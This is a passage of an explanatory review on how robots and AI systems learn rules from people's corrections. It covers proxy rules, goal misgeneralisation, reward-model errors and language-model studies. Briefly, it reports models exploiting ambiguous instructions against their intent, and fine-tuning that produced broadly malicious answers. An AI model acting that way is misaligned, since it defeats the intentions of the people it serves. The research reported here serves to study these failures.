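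A separate study at another 150 sites compared the parts of the method. On new scenes, the rule and open predictors without memory scored 0.551, compared with 0.492 for memory alone. On repeated scenes, they scored 0.621, compared with 0.653 for memory alone. Adding memory to the weighted mixture raised the score on repeated scenes to 0.656, and adding the gate raised it to 0.699. So the rules helped the robot in unfamiliar scenes, and the gate kept them from lowering its score in familiar ones. Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because Zhang and colleagues chose them after seeing the data.

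In these tests, the robot's list also excluded the whole family of rules containing the true one, so the robot had to rely on rules that gave similar verdicts. That makes the result more impressive, but the hidden rules still used the same kinds of facts as the robot's own rules. When the hidden rules took forms that the list could not express, the ladder's lead shrank to 0.022, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.002 to 0.044).

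Poor perception also limited the robot's performance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the camera's reading of each scene with the true facts, the score of the rule and open predictors on new scenes rose from 0.551 to 0.682. That closed less than half of the gap to a robot that knew the true rule, and they attribute the rest to the limited feedback and the removed rule families. Better inference from corrections will not fix perception errors, because a household robot that often mistakes a laptop for a tray will misapply even a correct laptop rule.

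In smaller development tests, an eight-billion-parameter language model wrote rules from the verdicts. It scored 0.235 below an ungated version of the mixture on new scenes, mostly because its rules were too narrow. A much more capable model did better, but the researchers tested it in only six runs.

### When the rule changes without notice

A household may buy a waterproof laptop, or a new housemate may object to things the others never minded. If someone tells the robot about the change, it can revise the rule, as TellOnce does. Otherwise, it has to detect that old verdicts no longer hold.

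Zhang and colleagues tested this by switching the hidden rule halfway through the run. With repeated scenes and no questions, the ladder scored 0.298 after the switch, slightly below memory alone at 0.317. They attribute this to the gate, which gives priority to precedents from before the change. Memory alone also gave recent verdicts more weight here, while the ladder's memory did not, and that may have helped memory alone adapt. But the difference is small, and in the study of the parts the ladder scored slightly higher after the change (0.372 against 0.351). Together, these results suggest that the ladder's usual advantage on repeated scenes is unreliable once the rule has changed. On new scenes, where there are no old precedents to repeat, the ladder with questions led by 0.167.

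One remedy is to delete memories that a new verdict contradicts. If the person rejects an action, the robot deletes earlier approvals of the same action in scenes where the camera recorded the same facts. After the rule changed, this raised the robot's score from 0.351 to 0.378, closing only about 5% of the gap to a robot that knew the new rule. It made no difference when the rule stayed the same.

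Rules can also become outdated. Before each new job, the ladder moves 0.2% of the probability across its rules back towards the starting values, so that no rule drops to zero. A new rule that started at 1 in 1,800 therefore keeps a probability of at least about one in a million. Each verdict that fits the new rule and contradicts the old one multiplies the odds in favour of the new rule by 19, so it takes about five such verdicts to overtake an old rule that was almost certain. Most people would get frustrated if they had to object to the same mistake five times.

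An early demonstration shows how a robot can keep following an outdated rule. A simulated arm learned to put a bowl on a white plate, and after six jobs the requirement changed to a blue plate. The arm then put the bowl on the white plate three more times without asking a question. Its confidence had fallen only to about 84%, still above the range in which it asks. None of the scenes was similar enough to an earlier one to trigger the gate, so this time the rules caused the errors. The other three jobs after the change failed because the arm could not find the bowl, and produced no verdict to learn from.

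### Comparison with language-model agents

A language model can also decide how far a correction applies by reading old corrections and choosing which ones matter now. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) presents DROC, a robot system that turns a spoken correction into general knowledge, such as a user's preference or a limit on what the robot can do, and retrieves what seems relevant when it is given a new task. DROC needed fewer corrections than the methods its developers compared it with. How far a correction applies then depends on how generally the system words the lesson and when it retrieves it.

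Zhang and colleagues compared the ladder with two agents of this kind in a simulation where a robot pushed coloured blocks and cups. The first agent used GPT-6.1 Sol with retrieved examples, a full record of its jobs and a page of rule notes it could edit. The second was an adapted version of CarryOn, a 2026 robot system that keeps notes about the user and the scene and can revise them. Each comparison covered six pairs of runs with 20 scored jobs per run, and in half the pairs the requirement changed without notice.

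| | Ladder | GPT-6.1 Sol agent | Ladder, second test | CarryOn adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs accepted, of 120 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 90 |
| Wrong actions dispatched | 13 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Optional questions asked | 6 | 11 | 7 | 17 |
| Decisions that ran out of time | 0 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Jobs accepted after a change, of 30 | 21 | 23 | 17 | 22 |

The ladder completed slightly more jobs and asked fewer questions, while the language-model agents took fewer wrong actions and handled changes better. The ladder may have completed more jobs partly because it never reached the 60-second limit on each decision. Which method is better also depends on how much each question counts against it. In the first test, the GPT-6.1 Sol agent is better if a question cancels out less than 0.4 of a completed job, and the ladder is better if it cancels out more. Six pairs of runs are too few to show that either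 method is better in general.

An adaptation of DROC completed 93 of 120 jobs with 13 wrong actions and 12 questions. It received only yes/no verdicts and a single pushing skill, so these results are weak evidence of how well DROC works with the spoken explanations it was designed for.

All the evidence for CRAFT comes from simulations in which programs or researchers wrote the requirements and a simulated person gave correct verdicts. The studies did not test CRAFT with people who change their minds mid-sentence, approve a placement out of politeness, or fail to notice one.

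### Corrections trained into a model's weights

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes weights that the model also uses for other requests, with no gate or list of rules to limit the correction. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that applies this too broadly might also drop emojis from messages to the user's friends.

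Their method, C3PO, builds its own training data from one sentence of feedback:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of requests to which the feedback might apply and writes examples of each.
2. It also writes near misses, which resemble those requests but fall outside the feedback. If the feedback asks for Python answers to contain only code, a near miss might ask which C++ libraries are good for trees.
3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
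4. The model answers everything as it normally would, then revises its answers to the relevant requests to follow the feedback.

Training then minimises a sum of three penalties:

loss = preference loss (relevant) + λ₁ × copying loss (unrelated) + λ₂ × copying loss (near misses)

The preference loss rewards the model for favouring the revised answers over the originals. The two copying losses penalise it for becoming less likely to give its original answers where the feedback does not apply. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the original behaviour.

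The researchers tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback with Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first column below shows how much better the model followed the feedback on relevant requests, where 1 is the maximum. The second shows how much its behaviour changed on unrelated requests and near misses, where 0 is ideal.

| Method | Relevant requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
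| The same, after reasoning about relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Preference training alone changed the model's behaviour more where the feedback did not apply than where it did. Putting the feedback in the prompt had the strongest effect on relevant requests, but it also heavily affected irrelevant ones, even with an instruction to apply the feedback selectively. C3PO kept most of the effect on relevant requests and changed responses to irrelevant ones much less. A stricter version, designed to preserve the probability of every possible next word, made the model noticeably worse at following the feedback.

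C3PO relies on GPT-4 to decide where the feedback applies when it writes the relevant requests and the near misses. If GPT-4 misjudges the user's meaning, the model will learn the wrong boundary. The feedback in the tests was also meant to apply only in some contexts, and some of it, such as the sentence about Python, named the context. The tests therefore show that a model can learn a boundary that someone has stated or that GPT-4 can guess, whereas a correction such as "Not there" names no context. The model dates from 2023, and GPT-4 did most of the scoring, so the figures are better for comparing these methods than for predicting how current models behave.

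C3PO can store each piece of feedback as a small set of extra weights. In ten tests, Stephan and colleagues added together the weights for two pieces of feedback, and the model followed both with almost no loss in performance. If this also works for more pieces of feedback, a developer might be able to remove one correction without retraining the rest, but Stephan and colleagues did not test long sequences of feedback.

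*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from written feedback, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow any critique, even a wrong one.

### When a successful repair misleads the next task

An agent that has failed at a task, received feedback and fixed its work has a record of what finally satisfied the user. Saving that record might help it with similar tasks. Zhang and Lin (2026) tested this in *After the Fix* by giving an agent a second task with a record of its original failure on the first task, a record of both the failure and the successful repair, or no record.

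The experiments used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, which simulates insurance and consulting workflows, and 100 from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. The APEX agents had either the files from the first task or only a text record. The table shows how many of the 100 second tasks passed. The number before each arrow is for the record of the failure, and the number after it is for the record with the repair.

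| What the agent received | ThinkingBox | APEX, with files | APEX, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the first task | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Full history | 23 → 67 | 42 → 41 | 45 → 45 |
| General procedures | 35 → 64 | 39 → 42 | 44 → 45 |
| Mixture of general and specific notes | 28 → 60 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 40 |

In ThinkingBox, repaired records helped a great deal, though part of the gain came from undoing harm caused by the bad records. With the full history, the repair turned 46 failures into successes, but an agent with no record had already passed 22 of those 46 tasks. A developer who compared only the old memory with the new one would mistake those 22 successes for benefits of having a memory. In APEX, repaired records gave no clear overall benefit. With the text-only full history, results improved on ten tasks and worsened on ten others, so there was no average effect.

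The agents' actions suggest why. ThinkingBox requires an agent to open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket for every customer, so this procedure applies even where the answer for one customer might be wrong for the next. With the full history, the repair cut violations of the procedure from 55 to 2.

One APEX repair did the opposite. The second task explicitly required mid-year discounting, which values a business as if each year's money arrives halfway through the year. The agent's notes from the first task described full-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent calculated both versions but submitted the full-year one, following the old approval instead of the explicit request. Agents with no record, or with only the record of the failure, passed this task.

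Specific notes can also help. In another pair, an agent with the uncorrected record combined 4,900 product rows, while one with the corrected record used the 2,500 rows the task had specified. The discounting note was flawed because it didn't specify when the approval applied. Zhang and Lin suggest storing each lesson with the requirement that justified it and the files or inputs it depended on, so that a later agent can check whether those conditions still hold. TellOnce's rules already record their scope, and adding the requirement behind each rule would let an agent check the scope against the reason for the rule. Zhang and Lin have not tested the idea, and they note that a general reminder to check the new task might work just as well.

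The feedback in this experiment came from simulated users whose diagnoses drew on hidden information about the errors. Real users would often give less precise corrections. The experiment also ran each combination of task and record only once, and the ThinkingBox pairs came from 15 groups of related tasks, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent comparisons would be.

### Permission to buy

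A shopping assistant that can predict exactly what someone likes may still be unable to determine whether it has permission to spend their money. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to act as a shopper described in a profile. For each possible purchase, participants chose the most the assistant was allowed to do: buy nothing, ask before buying, or buy automatically. The purchases varied in price, return policy, urgency, how well the item suited the shopper's taste, and whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern.

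The participants often disagreed. Even when everything about a purchase was favourable, they withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. But a simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers could predict whether that person would allow other automatic purchases, with a median score of 0.79 and a range of 0.61 to 0.93 across people. In a separate comparison, a model that combined a person's own answers with a starting estimate from the other participants was right 82% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing that person's more common answer. Shimizu and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same case twice, so it is unclear how stable the answers were.

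The researchers also turned each person's pattern into a short list of written rules and gave it to 16 language models. Without the list, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where that person had not allowed it. With the list, they did so in 11% to 48% of those cases. The rules came from the same cases the models then faced, so this tested whether the models would follow the rules, not whether the rules worked for new purchases.

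When the researchers trained a model on one person's answers about either clothes or hotel rooms and tested it on the other, it chose correctly among three options 31% to 32% of the time, no better than guessing. When trained and tested in the same domain, it was correct 83% to 91% of the time. Yet the two domains used the same factors, except that free cancellation replaced returns for hotel rooms.

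Only one participant had labelled enough cases for this test, and that person was a member of the research team. The wider group's answers do suggest that the two domains differ, since participants allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel answers but only 25% of fashion answers. An assistant that had learned from hotel bookings when it could buy without asking would probably do so too often when shopping for fashion.

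## Why a proxy can fit the corrections as well as the intended rule

If the laptop always stands near the table's edge, every objection to a glass beside it fits both the laptop rule and the edge rule. Fifty more of these objections will give the household robot no better basis for choosing between the rules than the first one did. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion, so the choice between them has to depend on something else.

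The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration. He defined "grue" to cover green things examined before a certain future date and blue things not examined before then. If every emerald examined so far is green, every one is also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, these observations support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally, but the two statements imply different colors for the first emerald examined after that date. The date in its definition doesn't rule out "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because they have based many more past predictions on it, which is a fact about people's habits rather than about the emeralds.

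A robot could likewise learn to keep drinks away from the laptop until the end of the year and away from the table's edge after that. No correction in a log that ends in December would contradict this rule.

### Agreement leaves the odds unchanged

For a learner that uses Bayes' rule, the argument takes one line:

odds after the verdicts = odds before × P(verdicts | intended rule) ÷ P(verdicts | proxy)

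The odds are the probability of the intended rule divided by the probability of the proxy. The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. If both rules give the same answer in a case, the verdict is equally probable under both, so the ratio is 1. Even a thousand such cases leave the odds unchanged, so only cases where the rules give different answers can change them.

Cases where the proxy and the intended rule disagree may be rare. Suppose the two rules disagree in 1% of situations and each logged case is an independent random draw. The chance that 100 cases contain no disagreement is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The system needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of at least one. If people react to only a fifth of the disagreements, because of the gaps in the log described earlier, it needs about 1,500. A robot that serves the same person at the same table every evening would need even more, since 300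 such deliveries are closer to one independent draw than to 300.

At the 5% error rate used earlier, a correct verdict on one discriminating case shifts the odds by a factor of 19. If the proxy started out ahead by 10 to 1, it ends slightly behind, at 1.9 to 1 in favour of the intended rule. A proxy with a bigger head start takes longer to overtake:

| Starting odds for the proxy | Correct discriminating verdicts needed to put the intended rule ahead | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of that many disagreements |
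|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1 | 299 |
| 100 to 1 | 2 | 473 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 3 | 628 |

A single mistaken verdict shifts the odds toward the proxy as much as a correct one shifts them toward the intended rule. In the first row, one mistake would put the proxy ahead by 190 to 1.

The number of cases a learner needs grows slowly with the number of wrong rules. Zhang and colleagues' robot considered about 1,800 rules for each site. If verdicts were never wrong, 1,044 random cases would give at least a 95% chance of exposing every one of 1,800 wrong rules, provided each disagreed with the intended rule in at least 1% of cases (1,800 × 0.99¹⁰⁴⁴ is just under 0.05). But this guarantee applies only if later cases come from the same source as the logged ones. While the laptop stays by the edge, the two rules may agree on every delivery, so the robot couldn't tell them apart however many deliveries it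 made, yet they may disagree on half of the deliveries once someone moves the laptop.

### Why a proxy may start ahead

Simpler rules often get a higher starting probability. One common scheme halves a rule's probability for every extra binary digit needed to write it down. An intended rule with an exception for screw-cap bottles might take ten more digits than a rule about the table's edge, which would make it 1,024 times less probable before the first correction. Three correct verdicts on cases where the two rules disagree would then be enough to reverse the order, but the robot may never get them.

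A neural network's design and training make some patterns easier for it to learn than others, even though it does not usually keep a list of rules with probabilities. Researchers call these learning tendencies *inductive biases*. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that many possible solutions fit any learner's data, so the learner needs inductive biases to select one.

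A proxy can also be easier to perceive than the thing people care about, and it may fit the corrections better than the intended rule does. Suppose a person objects to ten glasses, each beside the laptop and near the edge. The robot measures the distance to the edge correctly every time, but its camera misses the laptop in two of the ten scenes. In those two scenes, the laptop rule appears to allow the placement, so the objections count against it. Unless the robot accounts for camera errors, the two misses favour the edge rule by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, even though the person was objecting to the glass being beside the laptop every time.

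The proxy may even be the only candidate, as it is for a robot with no category for laptops. Such a robot gives the laptop rule a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 19.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The standard experiment on this problem used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, beside a wall. The agents earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

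The training reward was correct, since agents received it for reaching the coin. But in every training level, following a rule to go right would also have earned that reward. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), compared an agent trained on 100,000 levels with a crude program that switched at random between moving right and two variations on that movement. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and the follow-up suggests that this margin may simply come from avoiding monsters and lava.

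In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. With 100,000 levels, that is still 2,000 levels that distinguish the intended rule from the proxy. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that a neural network can need far more disagreements between the proxy and the intended rule than a perfect Bayesian learner would. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. Going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the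 region was quite large. The sample sizes calculated above are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast for a neural network.

It can be hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents had a "critic", which estimated how promising a situation was, and an "actor", which chose the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to go right, so an engineer who tested only the critic would have misdescribed what the agent did.

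### Which feature wins, and in what order

Sometimes the training data don't show which of two visible features matters. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, so its training fit a rule about colour as well as a rule about shape. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

Other agents have shown the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing their choices more than colour did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects that combined a colour and a shape, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that never appeared in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores like chess ratings, fitted to the choices in some pairs, correctly predicted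 which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. But because the preferred feature differs between studies, a developer can't rely on a general rule such as "networks go by colour" to predict which proxy an agent will follow.

The order of training also mattered. Most of the agents learned one goal and then another. After the second stage, they still valued features of the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents put more weight on it and learned much less about whatever was new in the second goal.

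If corrections work in a similar way, a robot that first learns to avoid the edge may learn little about laptops when people later object to glasses placed near both, because the edge rule already predicts those objections. However, Brown and Young studied small agents that had fixed goals and received no corrections.

### Accurate reward models that reward the wrong thing

CoinRun's designers wrote the reward themselves, but systems that learn from people's judgments have to learn the reward too, and a proxy can enter at that stage. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot movements, made by a program that knew the true reward. They checked each reward model on new pairs, then trained a robot to maximise the model's score. For comparison,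 they trained another robot on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot was supposed to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Almost all the movements in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the distance between the spoon and the mouth rose and fell together with a second measurement, how far the spoon was in front of the mouth. The distance can't fall below zero, but the second measurement becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned to favour low values of the second measurement, so it scored a spoon behind the person's head higher than one in the mouth.

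In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 45, compared with 3.4 for the robot that usually reached the target. So the training worked in the sense that the robot learned behaviour its reward model scored highly.

The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and had the same gaps, so high accuracy did not reveal the problem. Tien and colleagues found that some models with over 99% accuracy still produced poor behaviour, and that raising accuracy sometimes made behaviour worse. Removing irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input helped much more. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of such measurements left in.

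More data of the same kind also helps only to a limited extent. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) increased the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 in another robot experiment. The standard methods improved slightly and then plateaued, which the paper attributes to the extra samples reinforcing their reliance on the wrong features.

### Recent tests on language models

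The small networks in these early experiments started with no knowledge of the world, but researchers have produced similar failures in language models, which start with a great deal of it.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions. Half the answers were by a character called Alice and half by one called Bob. Alice answered correctly if the question carried the label A and refused if it carried the label B. Bob did the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

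The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. When the same questions were labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model answered almost every question as Alice. Training on questions labelled B instead led the model to answer as Bob. The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

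A person who rewards correct answers presumably wants correct answers under either label. But fine-tuning had left the model with only two behaviours to choose between, neither of which was answering correctly under both labels. The model had not lacked the ability, since it could answer 65% of the questions before fine-tuning. The experiment resembles the case of the robot with no category for laptops. Because the researchers deliberately created the fault, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

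Barzdukas and colleagues also prove a result about learners that hold a mixture of behaviours and adjust their shares by following the gradient of the reward. Behaviours that earn less than the maximum reward die out. If two behaviours both earn the maximum, the one that started with the larger share increases its lead. This is worse than Bayes' rule, which leaves the odds between two rules unchanged when both fit the corrections equally well.

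Suppose a proxy starts with a 50% share, the intended rule with 5% and a rule that always fails with 45%. The proxy and the intended rule both earn full reward in every training case, so no case favours the proxy over the intended rule. Yet under the equations used by Barzdukas and colleagues, the proxy's lead over the intended rule grows from 10:1 to about 82:1 by the time the failing rule's share has dropped to 1%. The equations describe a simplified learner whose behaviours never change, but they give a reason to doubt that training on cases that don't distinguish the proxy from the intended rule is harmless.

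*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the training set contained only positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't. Models trained on it learned to predict a positive verdict whenever a review mentioned ambiance. The filter had removed every review for which the customer's opinion and the mention of ambiance would have predicted different verdicts.

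Preference data can have this structure even when no one has filtered it for an experiment. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about which answers are more helpful or more harmless. In the original data, the type of prompt and the person's objective are perfectly correlated. A reward model trained on such data can't learn what a person would prefer if they had the other objective for the same prompt.

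### Preferences and irrationality cannot be separated by observation alone

The laptop rule and the edge rule make different predictions, so a case where those predictions differ could decide between them. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an ambiguity that no observation of behaviour can remove.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, even if it is only a planner that produces the same actions whatever the person wants.

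A person who always objects to glasses beside the laptop might want to keep it dry and act sensibly. They might also want it soaked and always choose the worst way to achieve that, or not care either way and say "Not there" out of habit. All three explanations fit everything the person has done and will ever do. The formula for noisily rational choice contains the same ambiguity. It depends only on the product of the person's rationality, β, and the reward, r, so reversing the signs of both changes none of its predictions. Engineers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they like.

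Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both adds very little to that program, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's real aims from their exact opposite. Some useless explanations are among the simplest possible, such as a program that reproduces the person's behaviour and treats whatever they do as what they want.

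The result assumes that the observer knows how the person would act in every situation, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data. It also assumes that any planner is allowed and that simplicity is the only reason to prefer one explanation over another. The programming language must be "reasonable", meaning that operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the useless ones.

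An engineer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by adding an assumption about people that doesn't come from watching them. That assumption may be false in a particular case, such as when the person objects only because they expect the robot's arm to knock the glass over.

### A small average error can hide a large loss

Accurate reward models can lead to poor results beyond the three robot tasks where Tien and colleagues found this problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model can have a low average error on its data while a system trained to maximise its scores has high *regret*, meaning that it does much worse than the best possible behaviour.

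Suppose the household robot is placing glasses on a table where acceptable spots have a true value of 0.9 and the laptop's keyboard has a true value of 0. Glasses on the keyboard make up 0.5% of the data. A reward model scores every other spot correctly but gives the keyboard a 1. Its average error is only 0.005, but a robot that maximises the score will put every glass on the keyboard.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the data cover every situation, a low enough error guarantees low regret. In the example, an average error below 0.0045 would keep the keyboard's score under 0.9. However, the required error depends on how rare the dangerous cases are. If glasses on the keyboard made up one case in a million, the model would have to be almost perfect. For any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow the mismatch.

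These worst-case results cover every reward model with a given average error, including ones that no real training process would produce, so they don't predict how often the mismatch occurs. The simplest versions also assume the system maximises its score without restraint. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can persist even with this penalty.

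*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the mechanism with a simpler equation:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

If the learned reward is r = αq + (1 − α)s, then q is how acceptable an output really is, and s is a feature that earned reward in the preference data but doesn't make an output acceptable. With α at 0.8, an output with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.72, while one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.76, so the system picks the worse output. As long as good outputs in the data also had high s, nobody checking the scores would have seen anything wrong.

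### How far knowledge of people helps

One reply is that real learners don't treat all rules alike. People hardly ever care about "grue", and a model can learn this from the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on, which includes accounts of spilled drinks and broken laptops. It can therefore assign a high initial probability to the kinds of rules people have, and a few corrections may be enough to pick one out.

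Armstrong and Mindermann offer a version of this reply themselves. People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A language model could pick up those assumptions from text, although it would still have to assume that people are usually sincere when they say what they want.

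Some evidence suggests that such knowledge changes what a model infers. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* argues that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch, so the CoinRun agents may be a poor guide to language models. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that a language model tuned on people's answers closely matched how they guess logical rules from examples. However, those rules concerned properties such as shape, so the match doesn't show that the model would know what a particular person wants.

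*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that, in a card game, larger models generally inferred correctly that an opponent would want the user to get fewer points. But in a tax scenario, models often reasoned about the wider economy and concluded that the government wanted the taxpayer to pay less, so their general knowledge led them away from the ordinary reading. As the title indicates, a model can also recognise that an instruction is ambiguous and use the ambiguity to act against the intention behind it.

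Pretrained knowledge can also favour a rule that nobody intended. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studied language models fine-tuned on narrow sets of harmful answers. The models could have learned to misbehave only on the topic in the data, but they often gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers found that misbehaving across topics was a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving on one. An earlier account of the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that they got models to give bad medical advice without misbehaving elsewhere, but had to add a penalty for changing the models' behaviour in other areas. Experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict the broad effect, so even specialists don't reliably know which rules a pretrained model will favour.

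The restaurant experiment is further evidence that a model can know the right concept and still learn a proxy. Language models are normally good at telling praise from complaint, but they learned the shortcut when trained on reviews in which praise and talk of ambiance always went together. The researchers designed that data to cause the failure, so a more natural log with a few exceptions might not have caused it.

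Zhou and colleagues' simulated user, a recent language model, identified the right preference for 67% of real objections. That is far better than choosing blindly among all possible rules, but it still leaves about a third of objections with the wrong explanation.

Some of those errors may be unavoidable. A robot can learn from general knowledge that people worry about drinks near laptops and glasses near the edges of tables, but not whether this household has a toddler. If pretraining multiplies the laptop rule's starting odds by 100, it helps less than two correct verdicts on cases where the two rules disagree, which would multiply the odds by 361. If the household does have a toddler, pretraining has given that hundredfold advantage to the wrong rule.

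## Proxies found in real feedback, and the effect of optimising for them

### A logistics carrier's audit rules

When a shipment arrives damaged, auditors at the Chinese carrier SF Express rule on appeals about who is liable. They check several internal systems before deciding, and little of what they go by is written down. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, tried to recover the auditors' rules by recording two experts' windows, clicks and typing in 555 cases. One model turned 476 of these recordings into accounts of what the expert had checked and decided, and another wrote rules from those accounts.

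The first rules did not help the five language models tested, which made the right decision in 69.2% of cases on average with the rules and 70.3% without them. The rules described patterns that anyone could see in single cases but missed the conventions that the experts followed without thinking about them.

Zha and colleagues then improved the rules through a repair loop, in which an auditor's decision served as a correction whenever the rules gave a different answer:

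1. They applied the current rules to a fresh batch of 10 to 20 cases and compared the results with the auditors' decisions.
2. They sorted the errors into three types: no rule covered the case, a rule gave the wrong answer, or two rules conflicted.
3. They grouped errors that had the same cause and wrote one fix for each group. Any fix may break something else, so a few fixes for shared causes are safer than a separate fix for every error.
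4. They tested the changed rules on earlier cases. In an automated version of the loop, a drop of more than 2% on the previous batch cancels the round's changes.

In the third round, they added a rule to reject an appeal if the system showed a code for shared liability. But the system shows the current code, which a reviewer may have changed during the audit. A shared-liability code counts against an appeal if it was already there when the appeal came in, but a reviewer who has just reassigned the liability has in effect approved the appeal. The intended rule therefore depended on what the reviewer had done, and the displayed code was a proxy for that. The proxy presumably matched the intended rule in the errors that prompted it because nobody had changed the code in those cases.

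The difference became apparent in the fifth round, when accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers changed the rule to rely on the words reviewers use for their actions rather than on the current code. They also found an undocumented convention that "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment signals a reassignment. Accuracy returned to 90% in the next round.

These percentages come from very few cases. The fifth round had six errors at 70% accuracy, so its batch had 20 cases. The average error rate over all eight rounds was about 15%. At that rate, a batch of 20 would have six or more errors about 7% of the time, so one such batch in eight rounds would not be surprising. The cause the researchers found when they traced the errors is better evidence for the proxy, since two fixes resolved four of the six.

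They found another proxy in the seventh round. The rules had treated any action by headquarters as a sign that it had accepted the appeal, but headquarters sometimes does something other than what the appellant asked for.

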